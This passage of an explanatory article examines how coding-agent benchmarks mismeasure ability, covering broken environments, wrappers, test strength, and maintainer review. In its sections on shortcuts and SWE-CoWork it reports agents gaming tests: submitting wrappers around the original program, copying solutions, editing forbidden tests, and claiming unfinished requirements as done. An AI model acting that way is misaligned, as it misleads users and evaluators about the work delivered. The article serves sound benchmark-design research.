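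Neither rate applies directly to whole-system benchmarks. Agents in RepoMod-Bench have the complete source code of the original program, and agents in ProgramBench can run the original, so they can find details that a description leaves out. Unstated requirements are more of a risk when the agent has only a written description, as in AppForge.

### When the reference solution fails

Correct code can also fail because the environment is broken. The simplest check is to submit the reference solution and see whether it passes. The Centre for Software Excellence's *Before You Score the Model, Score the Benchmark* (May 2026) reports the results of this check on FeatBench, a benchmark of 156 tasks in which agents add features to existing Python projects. The reference solutions are the changes that the projects' developers made. Over five runs, these solutions completed only 37.3% of the tasks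 on average.

About a third of the tasks come from one project, Conan, and they failed every time, apparently because of a faulty build configuration. Other tasks lacked software modules or memory, and some tests failed only when run in parallel with others. After a first round of repairs to the environment, the reference solutions completed 83.3% of the tasks, and GPT-5's score on the same tasks rose from 21.8% to 41.0%. With a different harness, further repairs and one task removed, the reference solutions reached 99.8%.

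Many of the failures were random. When the Centre for Software Excellence ran the reference solutions 20 times in the partly repaired environment, they passed every time on only 66 of the 156 tasks. An agent that fails one of the other 90 may have written correct code that failed by chance.

Even a well-maintained benchmark can fail correct code because of the environment it runs in. In the Centre's first setup, the reference solutions for SWE-bench Verified solved 454 of the 500 tasks. The number rose to 481 after the researchers downloaded the official container images again, and it averaged 492.8 over ten runs outside their company network. In total, the score rose by almost 8 percentage points with the same code and tests.

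Before anyone tests a model, the Centre recommends running the reference solution, which should pass nearly every task, and an empty submission, which should pass none. *ABC-Bench* used a version of this check, keeping a task only if the complete project passed the tests and the project with the code removed failed them. Readers can therefore be fairly confident that each service can run and that the tests detect missing code.

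Running the tests on the reference solution can't show that they are too strict, because that solution contains the details they require. Finding overly strict tests takes code written by someone who hasn't seen the solution. For SWE-Bench Pro V2, a second engineer wrote code from each revised description without seeing the original solution, and Dan and colleagues kept the revision only if that code passed the hidden tests.

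### Crashes and lost points

Some runs that end in an environment error would have failed anyway. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes running Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, under six settings for processor and memory limits. With strict limits, 5.8% of tasks ended in an infrastructure error, usually because the container exceeded its limit. Without limits, the error rate fell to 0.5% and the model's score was 6 percentage points higher.

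Tripling the strict limits reduced the errors to 2.1%, but any change in the score was within the range of chance. According to Anthropic, most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. The score rose clearly only with still more memory, which let the agent use methods that had been impossible before, such as installing large libraries. Part of the 6-point gain therefore came from easier conditions, and assuming that every crashed run would otherwise have passed would overstate the agent's ability. The benchmark's developers have since used Anthropic's method to set the limits for Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

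Faults of this kind can change scores without changing the order of the agents much. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) reports faults in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Repairing the tasks raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points, but the rankings before and after the repairs had a correlation of 0.958. In Aggarwal and Hu's study, by contrast, counting every patch that passed the looser tests would change the rank of 28 of the 30 submissions, by up to ten places. Those 30 were the best on their leaderboard and presumably had similar scores, so small corrections could reorder them.

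## High pass rates without the requested system

Functional tests don't show how a program produced its output. If the task is to rewrite a system, an agent can pass the tests by submitting a program that runs the old system to produce the output. The test pass rate then overstates what the agent built, even if every test is correct.

### Codex CLI's 99.5%

Li and colleagues found this problem in a preliminary experiment on ten RepoMod-Bench projects. They prompted Codex CLI for a program that built without errors and behaved exactly like the original, but didn't forbid shortcuts. Its submissions passed 99.5% of the tests, yet only three of the ten were real translations: a 14-line web service, a small task manager and the query language jmespath. Five were wrappers, short programs in the new language that pass every command to the original program and return its output. The other two used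 external libraries or copies of existing projects that already did the job.

Claude Code attempted real translations of nine projects and used an external library for the tenth, a TOML parser. It translated far more of the software than the top-scoring agent but came second on pass rate because its translations had bugs.

Codex CLI wrote a wrapper for jq instead of translating it. In its log, it described the translation as a big task and full compatibility as unrealistic. It then considered running the existing jq program, wrote that this "feels like cheating", and concluded that users might accept it given the time constraints. The wrapper is a Go program that finds the C version of jq in the source directory and runs it. It compiles, so it also counts as a build success. It passed the tests only because the original was still on the same machine, and it would not work if installed alone.

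Using an existing library is easier to defend. A company that wants to stop maintaining C code may be happy with a Go library that does the same job, and an experienced developer might well suggest one. But the pass rate then mostly measures the work of the library's authors.

Li and colleagues responded by adding constraints to the prompt that forbid running the original program, calling its code from the new language, and using libraries that provide the core functionality. They also warned in the prompt that violations would score 0% and that a partial but genuine translation is worth more than a wrapper that passes every test. They report that this eliminated all shortcuts in later experiments, including the main one, but they don't describe how they checked.

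The later scores are consistent with this. The ten early projects appear to be the ones Li and colleagues used to test repeated sessions. In the main experiment, Codex CLI averaged 50.1% on those ten and Claude Code 73.2%, so the ranking reversed once both agents had to translate. Codex CLI scored 4.7% on jq. Its earlier wrapper must have passed at least 95% of the jq tests, because the ten-project average was 99.5%. Changes to the agent's version or the tests between the experiments may explain part of the drop.

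Telling a model not to cheat doesn't always prevent cheating. In one ProgramBench experiment, Yang and colleagues gave four models internet access but told them not to cheat. Nine AI judges then looked for runs where the model had found the original source code online or submitted a wrapper. A majority of the judges flagged 36% of tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 21% for Claude Opus 4.6, 20% for Gemini 3 Flash and 1% for GPT 5 mini. The judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of the tasks for the first three models, so these rates are rough. The standard version of ProgramBench blocks internet access instead of relying on the rule.

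The newest models may take fewer shortcuts. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) examined passing runs on the original SWE-Bench Pro for violations such as copying the solution from the project's version history. They found violations in 73% of the passed tasks they compared for Claude Fable 5 and 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but in 11% for Claude Fable 5.1 and none for GPT-6 Astra. The models didn't all run under the same conditions, so this comparison is only suggestive.

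### Why an untouched repository passes every test

Hong, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *SWE Refactor Bench*, argue that for some tasks, no set of functional tests can distinguish finished work from no work at all. Their benchmark, published in August, has 20 migrations of real open-source projects with 867,000 lines of code in total:

- Seven change the programming language, such as the compression library zlib from C to Java.
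- Seven change the framework, such as the web app Conduit from Vue to React.
- Three change the platform, such as the database SQLite from ordinary operating systems to WebAssembly.
- Three change the build tools, such as the Java library Gson from Maven to Gradle.

The agent starts with the complete working project and has 6 to 30 hours to produce a new version. The new version must behave exactly like the old one and must not use the old technology.

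When an agent fixes a bug, at least one test fails beforehand and passes afterwards, which is evidence that the agent did something. A migration has no such test, because its expected outputs come from running the original program, which therefore passes every test. An agent that returns the repository unchanged gets a test pass rate of 100%. Adding more tests doesn't help, because the original passes those too. Hong and colleagues call this "blindness".

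A common check on benchmarks is that the reference solution should pass nearly every task and an empty submission should pass none. Functional tests alone can't meet both conditions in these migrations, because the untouched repository is both the reference for correct behavior and the empty submission. RepoMod-Bench has a less severe version of this problem. Its agents start with an empty target directory, which scores zero, but they can still reuse the original program through a wrapper.

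### Three stages and a scoring formula

Hong and colleagues grade each submission in three stages:

1. **Migration audit.** GPT-5.6 Sol reads the old and new source code and answers between five and ten questions about the project, such as whether the build still compiles any C. It answers each question three times and the majority counts. A single failed question rejects the submission.
2. **Behavioral tests.** The harness compares the new program's behavior with results recorded from the original. The 20 tasks have 130,118 of these checks in total, and a submission must pass every check for its task.
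3. **Agentic verification.** Six coding agents get both versions of the code and one hour each to find a difference in behavior. A difference counts only if the agent writes a test that passes on the original and repeatedly fails on the new version.

If a submission fails the audit or any behavioral check, its score is 0. Otherwise:

score = 0.4 + 0.6 × (verifying agents that found no difference ÷ 6)

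For example, a submission scores 0.8 if four of the six agents find no difference. It scores 1 and counts as accepted only if none of the six finds one. The formula penalizes differences found by the fixed checks much more than those found by the agents. A submission that fails one of 20,000 checks scores 0, while one that passes them all scores 0.4 even if all six agents find a difference.

### Results of 520 runs

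Hong and colleagues tested eight models in Claude Code or Codex CLI. Some models ran at several effort settings, which control how much a model reasons, for a total of 26 configurations. Each configuration attempted every task once.

| Result | Runs | Share of 520 |
|---|---|---|
| Failed the audit and at least one check | 150 | 28.8% |
| Failed the audit but passed every check | 30 | 5.8% |
| Passed the audit but failed at least one check | 252 | 48.5% |
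| Passed both, but an agent found a difference | 60 | 11.5% |
| Accepted | 28 | 5.4% |

Judged by the behavioral tests alone, 118 runs (22.7%) would have counted as complete, more than four times the number accepted. The average test pass rate is more misleading still, as these configurations show:

| Model and effort setting | Average test pass rate | Tasks with every check passed, of 20 | Accepted, of 20 | Score, of 100 |
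|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, max | 93.9% | 5 | 2 | 19.5 |
| Claude Opus 5, xhigh | 92.8% | 12 | 5 | 47.0 |
| Claude Opus 5, low | 92.5% | 5 | 2 | 20.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, max | 90.7% | 3 | 0 | 7.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 84.1% | 7 | 4 | 28.5 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max, max | 74.7% | 6 | 2 | 10.0 |

Kimi K3 has the highest pass rate of the 26 configurations but less than half the score of Claude Opus 5 at xhigh. DeepSeek V4 Flash passed more than 90% of the checks on average without producing an accepted migration. With one attempt per task, a difference of two or three accepted tasks between models could be chance, but pass rates exceed acceptance rates by too much for chance to explain.

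Hong and colleagues say the 30 runs that failed only the audit preserved behavior by skipping the migration. In the plainest cases of this kind, an agent copies the old C code into a file with a new name, or writes a thin Rust layer that forwards every call to the old code. All 30 runs would also have passed a build check, because the harness can only test software that builds.

Some of these submissions did more of the requested work than "skipping" suggests. In the task to translate the Markdown converter cmark from C to Rust, five submissions passed all 4,184 checks, but all five failed the audit question on whether Rust is really the implementation. Claude Opus 5's version at high effort contained no C, but it reproduced the original's data structures field by field in "unsafe" Rust, code that can bypass the compiler's memory-safety checks. Those checks are a main reason to move from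 C to Rust, so rejecting the submission is defensible. The agent had still rewritten the program, and it would normally take a human reviewer to notice the fault.

Two researchers who were not involved in the benchmark reviewed the audit's decisions on 156 runs from six tasks. They agreed with 140, and the audit had been stricter in most of the disagreements. In those six tasks, the audit had rejected 15 runs that passed every check, and the researchers would have accepted two of them. The true number of unmigrated submissions is therefore probably slightly below 30. The researchers used the same questions as the audit, so their agreement doesn't show that the questions are fair.

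### The last 1%

A much larger group of 252 runs completed the migration but failed at least one check, often only a few. Of the 340 runs that passed the audit, 58% passed at least 99% of the checks and 36% passed at least 99.9%, but only 26% passed all. Among all 520 runs, 18 failed exactly one check.

Some of these single failures would affect every user. In the Conduit task, four models passed 21,768 of 21,769 checks (99.995%) and failed the same one. The original app uses hash routing, which puts the page's location after a # sign in the web address, so opening `/` takes the user to `/#/`. The new versions stayed at `/`. Hong and colleagues say this breaks every bookmark and shared link to the site. In the task for the Python library PyCryptodome, five models passed 380 of 381 checks, but their packages had an empty description, so the project's public download page would have been blank.

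Both faults look easy to repair, so a pass rate above 99% gives a fair idea of how much work the agent completed. But it can't show whether the software is ready to use, because the failed hash routing check counts the same as a check for a rare option.

In Zero2Repo, where agents build software from written requirements, the best ones also nearly passed the tasks they failed. Yang and colleagues report 121 submissions that were tested in full and failed. Of these, 95 passed at least 90% of the hidden tests and 23 passed at least 99%. The two best combinations of model and coding tool in October 2026, GPT-6 Astra in Codex CLI and Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode, completed 15 and 14 of the 17 tasks, and their failed submissions passed at least 94% of the tests.

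A new version of a program can pass every check and still behave differently from the original. In SWE Refactor Bench, 88 submissions passed both the audit and all the tests, but the verifying agents found a difference in behavior in 60 of them (68%). The median time to find one was 17 minutes. In ChartMuseum, a server written in Go, an extra space in an upload request's header sent the request to different code in the old and new versions. In SQLite, the new version left a temporary file on disk that the original would have deleted.

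Hong and colleagues consider every such difference decisive because they want a replacement that nobody would notice. An owner who has never seen a request with that extra space might disagree. The 68% also depends on which agents search for differences. The two verifiers that used Claude Opus 5 found differences in 55.7% and 53.4% of the submissions, while the other four found them in 21.6% to 26.1%. Without those two, 46 submissions would have been accepted instead of 28. Stronger verifiers would presumably accept fewer than 28, so acceptance rates from different panels aren't comparable.

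### Measuring the quality of a test suite

Stronger fixed tests would have caught some of these differences, so it helps to measure a test suite's quality before using it to grade agents. The simplest measure is coverage, which shows what code no test reaches. High coverage is weaker evidence that a suite is good, because no suite tries every input. Some AppForge apps, for example, passed every test and still crashed.

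Mutation testing measures more directly whether tests fail when software is wrong. Researchers insert a small fault into a correct program, such as changing "less than" to "less than or equal to", and run the test suite. If at least one test fails, the suite has caught the fault. They repeat this with many faults and calculate the share that the suite catches.

Some benchmarks, such as ProgramBench, use tests written by AI agents, so it matters how well those tests catch faults. In *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write tests from requirements without seeing the implementation, then ran each test on the correct software and on versions with inserted faults. Codex CLI with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash wrote tests that passed on the correct software for 82.8% of the requirements. The test also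 caught every fault that the developers' own test caught for only 33.8% of the requirements.

The second standard is demanding, since the passing tests from this combination caught 91% of those faults on average. The first is far too easy, because even an empty test can pass in the testing frameworks that Qi and colleagues used. ProgramBench's test-writing agent had an easier job than these agents because it could run the original program and read its source code, so its tests may well be better.

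Weak tests can inflate scores. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to strengthen the tests of SWE-bench Verified. The model first wrote tests for relevant lines that the existing tests missed. It then wrote plausible but wrong patches, and whenever one passed, it added a test to reject it. The new tests were stricter for half of the 500 tasks. The top 30 agents had produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests, and the new tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.8%). The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

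Some of those 2,184 patches may be correct, because stronger tests can also require details missing from the task description. One task is to change how the web framework Django passes a database password to another program. A new test rejects 25 patches because they don't convert non-text passwords to text. The original developers' patch does this, but Yu and colleagues' summary of the request doesn't mention such passwords. Their method includes a step that loosens tests tied too closely to the original patch, but it may not catch every case.

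Neither coverage nor mutation testing protects against a wrapper, because both help a suite detect wrong behavior and a wrapper behaves correctly. The Go program that runs the C version of jq would pass every test even in a suite that caught every possible fault.

To catch wrappers, benchmark designers have to try the shortcut themselves. Before releasing a Zero2Repo task, Yang and colleagues take an implementation that passes and make several bad versions of it by breaking a required behavior, replacing the code with an empty or hollow project, or adding a forbidden shortcut. The grading must reject every version. In these reviews, the team found a test suite that accepted a program violating a stated rule against input and output, and a task whose preinstalled tools already included the software the agent was supposed to write.

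### The score of an empty submission

An even simpler check is to grade a submission that does nothing. Some well-known benchmarks give such a submission credit. τ-bench tests whether AI agents can handle customer requests for an airline and a shop. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that did nothing scored 38% on the airline tasks and 6% on the shop tasks. In some of these tasks, the correct response is to refuse a refund, and the grader checks only that the database hasn't changed. By contrast, *MultiVerse*, a November 2026 benchmark of tasks that span several online services, reports that its do-nothing agent completed none of 397 tasks.

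For benchmarks that grade whole programs, the equivalent is a dummy program like the one in ProgramBench. *ProgramGym* (2026), a system for creating similar tasks, also runs every test on a program that produces no meaningful output and marks the tests that still pass.

Build success needs the same check. *Beyond Leaderboards* (October 2026), a paper on evaluating models for specific uses, proposes using a metric as a headline result only if a reference agent outscores an agent that does nothing. In the paper's own project, which converts code from Oracle databases to PostgreSQL, an empty conversion outscored the agent on every headline metric published up to that point. One of these metrics, much like build success, recorded whether PostgreSQL accepted the converted code. Another compared the outputs of the original and converted code and treated two empty outputs as identical, even though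 the original code produced no output in 11 of the first 20 cases.

By this rule, build success can't be the main result when an agent starts with software that already builds, as in OpenHarmony Bench, because no agent can score higher than one that changes nothing. An agent that starts from an empty directory has to write something to pass the build, but an empty `main` function is enough.

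## Whether people would accept software that passes its tests

Build success and test pass rate are both proxies for whether a person would decide to use the software. In open-source projects, maintainers, who are responsible for the project, make this decision when a developer submits a change as a pull request. They either merge it into the main code or ask for revisions. Researchers can therefore have people review agents' pull requests and compare their verdicts with the test results.

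### Fifteen pull requests, none ready to merge

METR's August 2025 *Research Update* tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 issues (requests for a fix or a new feature) from two large open-source projects. Fifteen came from stdlib, a JavaScript library with 8 million lines of code, and three from Hypothesis, a Python testing tool. The projects' developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours per issue, with an average of 1.3 hours. The agent worked in a basic scaffold with all dependencies already installed. METR then ran tests the agent had not seen, which the developers had written for their own solutions. On average, the agent passed all of an issue's tests 38% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 19 percentage points.

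METR's researchers also read one randomly chosen submission for each of 15 issues and checked it for five kinds of fault. A submission counted as ready to merge only if it had none of them. None of the 15 met this standard, although four had passed all their tests.

| Fault | Submissions that failed the tests | Submissions that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 11 of 11 | 1 of 4 |
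| Too few tests written for the new code | 10 of 11 | 4 of 4 |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 8 of 9 | 3 of 4 |
| Formatting or type errors | 8 of 11 | 3 of 4 |
| Other quality problems, such as verbose or brittle code | 7 of 11 | 2 of 4 |

Every submission had at least three of these faults, so dropping any two of the standards would still have left all 15 unready. In this small sample, faults on the four standards other than core functionality were about as common in submissions that passed the tests as in those that failed.

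One of the four test-passing submissions added a stdlib function that cuts text without splitting emoji and other characters made of several parts. It passed all 26 tests, and METR judged it functionally identical to the human version. But its tests and documentation were inadequate, it broke formatting rules, and it counted characters with new code although the library already had a function for that.

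METR estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to make a submission ready to merge, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. Those 26 minutes are about a third of the time the original developers took to do the whole job. The estimates are rough, and METR's researchers made them by comparing each submission with the human solution, without asking the projects' developers.

Four test-passing submissions are too few to show that such work is never ready to merge. If half of all test-passing submissions were ready, a sample of four would still contain none that were about one time in 16. The two projects also have unusually high standards. METR prompted the agent to run the projects' formatting checks but did not explicitly ask for documentation, so a better prompt might have prevented some of the faults.

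### Maintainers review newer models

In METR's larger follow-up, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (March 2026), four project maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified. Two maintain the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one the documentation generator Sphinx and one the testing tool pytest. The patches covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues and came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before, and didn't tell the maintainers who had written which patch.

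The maintainers accepted each patch or requested changes, as they would in their normal work. To make allowances for the agents, METR removed leftover debugging files from the patches and asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, the fault shared by all four test-passing submissions in the earlier study. Because the maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks on such old versions of the code, METR also told them that the patches had passed an automated grader.

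On average across the five models, the share of issues with an acceptable patch was 34.9 percentage points lower when maintainers judged the patches than when tests did. METR's published averages imply that the maintainers accepted slightly less than 40% of the AI patches that had passed the tests. They accepted 68% of the human patches.

METR divides each model's acceptance rate by the 68% that human patches achieved, so a model whose patches the maintainers accept for 34% of issues gets an adjusted score of 50%. This adjustment shrinks the gap between test scores and maintainer acceptance to 24.2 points, and METR concludes that maintainers would still not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

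The gap also affects estimates of how long a task a model can handle. METR calculated the length of task, in human working time, at which each model succeeds half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes when success was judged by the tests and about 8 minutes when it was judged by the maintainers. The issues in SWE-bench Verified vary too little in how long they take for these figures to be precise, but METR considers the large difference between them reliable.

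The maintainers gave a main reason for rejecting each test-passing patch: it didn't fix the reported problem, it broke other code, or it worked but fell short of the project's standards. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude Opus 4 failed the tests less often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers rejected many of the additional passing patches for code quality, so its acceptance rate hardly rose. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality, and GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

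The evidence that the gap between test scores and acceptance is growing is weak. Across all five models, adjusted acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. When METR left out GPT-5, which had not led the benchmark at its release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The newest model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025, so the study can't show whether the models of late 2026 have closed the gap.

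### How reliable is a maintainer's decision?

The human baseline shows that acceptance is an imperfect standard. Maintainers of these projects had already merged all 47 human patches, yet METR's reviewers rejected about 15 of them. Some of these rejections must reflect disagreement over details, since the reviewers rated the average human patch as 90% of the way to being mergeable. Standards may also have changed since the patches were new, and reviewers may have been more cautious without the automatic checks.

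METR tested whether this strictness about final details explained the result. It counted a patch as good enough if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, a standard that about 85% of the human patches met. The AI models' adjusted scores were still roughly half their test scores, so final details don't mainly explain the gap.

The baseline comes from only 47 human patches, so the true acceptance rate for human work could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%. The adjusted acceptance rate for test-passing AI patches would then be between just under 50% and about 70%. METR's confidence intervals leave out this uncertainty. The results may also depend on individual reviewers. The adjusted gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn and 23.3 for Sphinx, but 43.1 for pytest, where a single maintainer made every decision. That maintainer may be strict, or pytest may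 be a harder project for agents.

The comparison with human patches is also unfair to the agents in one respect. The human patches are final versions, which people could revise after comments from maintainers before submitting them, while each model had one attempt and no feedback. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing mergeable patches. The result measures what they delivered unaided, as a test pass rate normally does.

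### Whether style should count

Maintainers judge some things that users of the finished program never see, such as code formatting, and this may explain part of their disagreement with the tests. In METR's earlier study, three of the four test-passing submissions would have been acceptable if only core functionality had counted. The fourth still had a functional fault, and the maintainers in the later study also rejected test-passing patches for functional reasons. The test pass rate would therefore overstate how much work is acceptable even to someone who doesn't care about style.

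Quality standards exist largely because other developers must work on the code later. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Gupta (2026) tested whether agent-written code makes that work harder. The benchmark has 280 chains of 20 requests, drawn from 140 open-source projects, and each request builds on the code from the previous ones. Ten agents completed 95% of the requests on average when they got each one separately, but 51% in chains. Gupta attributes the drop to undetected mistakes and finds that agents' code, once someone has checked it, is nearly as good a base for later requests as human code.

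Agents also did the later work in these chains, so the finding doesn't show that people would find the code easy to read or maintain. But it suggests that some of the faults maintainers object to would do little harm in a project that agents maintain. METR also raises this possibility but thinks it somewhat unlikely, because documentation and tests become more useful as a project grows.

*The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper from June, argues that coding agents can displace human inspection altogether. If that happened, a maintainer's approval would no longer be the natural standard for usable software. Part of its evidence is the rise in SWE-bench scores from about 1.7% for an early GPT-4 system to more than 70% for the best agents in late 2025. But METR found that test scores of this kind far exceed the rate at which maintainers accept the patches, so the rise can't show that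 the maintainers' objections were unnecessary. Writing a patch is also a different skill from judging one. When Gupta asked agents whether an implementation was correct, they were right 53% of the time, hardly better than guessing.

### Passing tests and meeting requirements

METR's studies cover changes to existing projects, and the human patches in the second study changed only about 17 lines on average. For whole programs, Zeng, Li and colleagues compared test results with another standard in *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Agent System in End-to-End Software Development*. In their November 2025 benchmark, E2EDevBench, an agent gets a written list of requirements for one of 50 Python packages and has to write the package from scratch. The original packages average about 2,000 lines of code.

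The agent can organize its code freely, so the original tests usually don't fit it. A second agent rewrites the tests to match the new code, which it isn't allowed to change. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then reads the requirements, the code and the test results and marks each requirement as implemented or not. It does this three times, and a requirement counts as met only if it is marked as implemented every time.

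Zeng and colleagues tried Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash in three workflows. In the first, a single agent did everything. The second divided the work between a developer and a tester, and the third added a designer.

| Workflow | Model | Tests passed | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Flash | 76.6% | 48.5% |
| Single agent | Pro | 76.2% | 43.0% |
| Developer, tester | Flash | 75.4% | 45.5% |
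| Developer, tester | Pro | 80.0% | 53.5% |
| Designer, developer, tester | Flash | 67.2% | 22.6% |
| Designer, developer, tester | Pro | 63.3% | 32.8% |

Even the best combination, which passed 80% of the tests, met only slightly more than half of the requirements. The same combination ranks best and the same workflow ranks worst on both measures, but closer comparisons can reverse. In the last workflow, Flash passed more tests than Pro, but the share of requirements it met was 10 percentage points lower.

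Much of the gap seems to come from tests the agents wrote themselves. The pass rates in the table appear to combine these with the adapted original tests, because the averages nearly match those Zeng and colleagues give for both sets together. Agents' code passed 93.1% of the agents' own tests but only 59.7% of the adapted ones. Agents met an average of 41% of the requirements across the six combinations, so using only the adapted tests would reduce the gap from more than 30 points to about 19. An agent that overlooks a requirement is unlikely to write a test for it, so including its own tests hides omissions.

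The strict marking rule lowers the requirements figure, because a single dissenting answer denies credit. The judge can also be wrong. Three computer science graduate students marked the same 546 requirements from ten of the generated projects. The model agreed with each student on 76% to 84% of the requirements, nearly as often as the students agreed with one another (78% to 88%). Even on simple yes-or-no questions about single requirements, the students disagreed with one another at least 12% of the time. Zeng and colleagues don't give a score for the original packages under the same judge, so there is no human baseline like METR's.

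To find out what went wrong, the researchers classified 1,000 unmet requirements, using a language model for the first pass and people for corrections:

| What happened to the requirement | Share |
|---|---|
| The feature was missing entirely | 32.4% |
| The feature was only partly there | 18.1% |
| The feature was complete but behaved incorrectly | 34.1% |
| The feature depended on something else that was broken or missing | 15.3% |

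Zeng and colleagues conclude that omission was the main fault. This is true if missing and partial features are counted together (50.5%), but incorrect behavior is the largest single category. Their analysis of causes supports the emphasis on omission. The agent overlooked the requirement during planning in 27.9% of cases and misunderstood or oversimplified it in another 22.2%. Only 3.2% of failures came from a technical problem the agent couldn't solve. All these results describe models from 2025.

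### SWE-CoWork: most of the tests, few finished assignments

Much newer models still leave out requirements. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, November 2026) describes a benchmark of 101 development assignments, each from a different real project, in 11 programming languages. Each assignment takes place in a simulated company where a language model plays the agent's 26 colleagues. The agent starts with a brief handoff and has to find the remaining requirements by asking colleagues and searching company records, which sometimes conflict.

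According to KIberblick's *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (2026), a German trade report on the benchmark, the reference solutions to the assignments add nearly 3,000 lines of code in 60 files on average, and an agent has eight hours. An assignment counts as complete only if all its tests pass. The test pass rate below covers the tests for new behavior, which fail before the agent starts work.

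| Model | Tests passed | Assignments completed, of 101 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% | 7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% | 8 |
| Seed Evolving | 39.1% | 1 |

Either of the two leading models would have delivered the whole assignment to an employer less than 8% of the time. The other eight models completed at most one assignment each.

In a second experiment, two models got the complete requirements at the start. GPT-6 Astra's pass rate rose by about 16 points to nearly 79%, and Seed Evolving's rose by about as much, but neither model completed any more assignments. The higher pass rates reflected that the agents built more of what the company wanted, but they did not indicate how often the agents finished an assignment.

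SWE-CoWork measures delivery by tests, and no person was asked to judge the results. Some of the incomplete work might satisfy a lenient manager, and some of the tests may be too strict. But a manager who trusted the agent's own account would often accept unfinished work. Claude Opus 5.5 reported 826 requirements as done in its handover notes, and 255 of them (31%) failed their tests. According to KIberblick, agents also changed or deleted test code in 15 of the 94 assignments that forbade changes to existing tests. A reviewer could reject such a submission even if every new feature worked.

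Asking more questions would solve only part of the problem. Claude Opus 5.5 usually put its first question about a task to the right colleague, but it obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. In 153 of the 450 cases where a colleague asked it to wait, it never followed up. But of the failed tests that the researchers could trace to a requirement, 56% involved one that the agent knew about but implemented incompletely or incorrectly.

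### How well each metric predicts acceptance

A failed test seems to predict rejection better than a passed test predicts acceptance. In METR's second study, the maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues. For only one of those issues did they find a valid patch that the tests had wrongly rejected. The true rate of wrongly rejected work may well be higher than one in 27, because METR didn't choose these patches at random and OpenAI's audits found many overly strict tests.

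Neither of METR's studies recorded build success, but the second suggests that a successful build would have been a weak predictor of acceptance. Maintainers accepted patches from about 22% of all attempts, if patches that failed the tests are counted as rejected. The agents started from working Python projects, so most of their patches probably still installed and loaded. If all of them did, a patch that built had only about a 22% chance of acceptance, compared with nearly 40% for one that passed the tests. A failed build would be more informative than a successful one, since a maintainer has little reason to merge a change that stops the project from building.

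Partial pass rates are harder to connect with acceptance. METR's maintainers reviewed patches that had passed every required test, so their decisions can't show whether a program that passes 95% of its tests is much more acceptable than one that passes 70%. One failed check can also matter more than a hundred others, as with the single check in SWE Refactor Bench that represented every bookmark to a website.

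None of these studies asked people who wanted a whole program whether they would use the one an agent had built. METR's maintainers judged small patches, Zeng and colleagues' students judged individual requirements, and SWE-CoWork relied on tests. The owner of a complete port like those in RepoMod-Bench might care less about code style than a maintainer does, because there is no existing code to match, or might care more, because the owner's developers would have to learn all of it. A study could measure acceptance directly by having owners decide whether to replace the original with the port, using ports written by people as a baseline.

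## Reporting the two metrics together

People choosing an agent rarely have reviewers' judgments of whole programs, so they rely on published scores. But two agents with the same average test pass rate can deliver very different software.

### Two agents with the same average

Suppose two agents attempt the same 20 projects. Agent A's code builds in 16 of them. Six of those programs pass every test, five pass 90% of their tests and five pass 10%. Agent B's code builds in all 20, and each program passes 55% of its tests.

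| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Build success | 80% | 100% |
| Gated pass rate | 55% | 55% |
| Conditional pass rate | 68.8% | 55% |
| Full completion rate | 30% | 0% |

The agents tie on gated pass rate. B leads on build success, and A leads on the other two measures. A is clearly better for someone who wants finished software, since it delivered six finished programs and five more that fail only a tenth of their tests. B finished no programs, but a team that needs a rough version of every product for a demonstration might prefer it.

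Build success and gated pass rate are more informative together than alone. They show that A lost points on four projects that failed to build, while all of B's lost points came from programs that built but behaved incorrectly. Build errors are therefore worth examining for A but not for B.

The two metrics together don't show whether Agent A finished any projects. An Agent C that also built 16 projects, each passing 68.8% of its tests, would have the same build success, gated pass rate and conditional pass rate as A, but would have finished no projects. Only the full completion rate would distinguish A from C, so a report needs to include it too.

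Some differences appear only in the results for each project. If A's ten unfinished programs each passed 50% of their tests, every figure in the table would stay the same, but A would no longer have five programs that were nearly done.

### Objections to a separate build score

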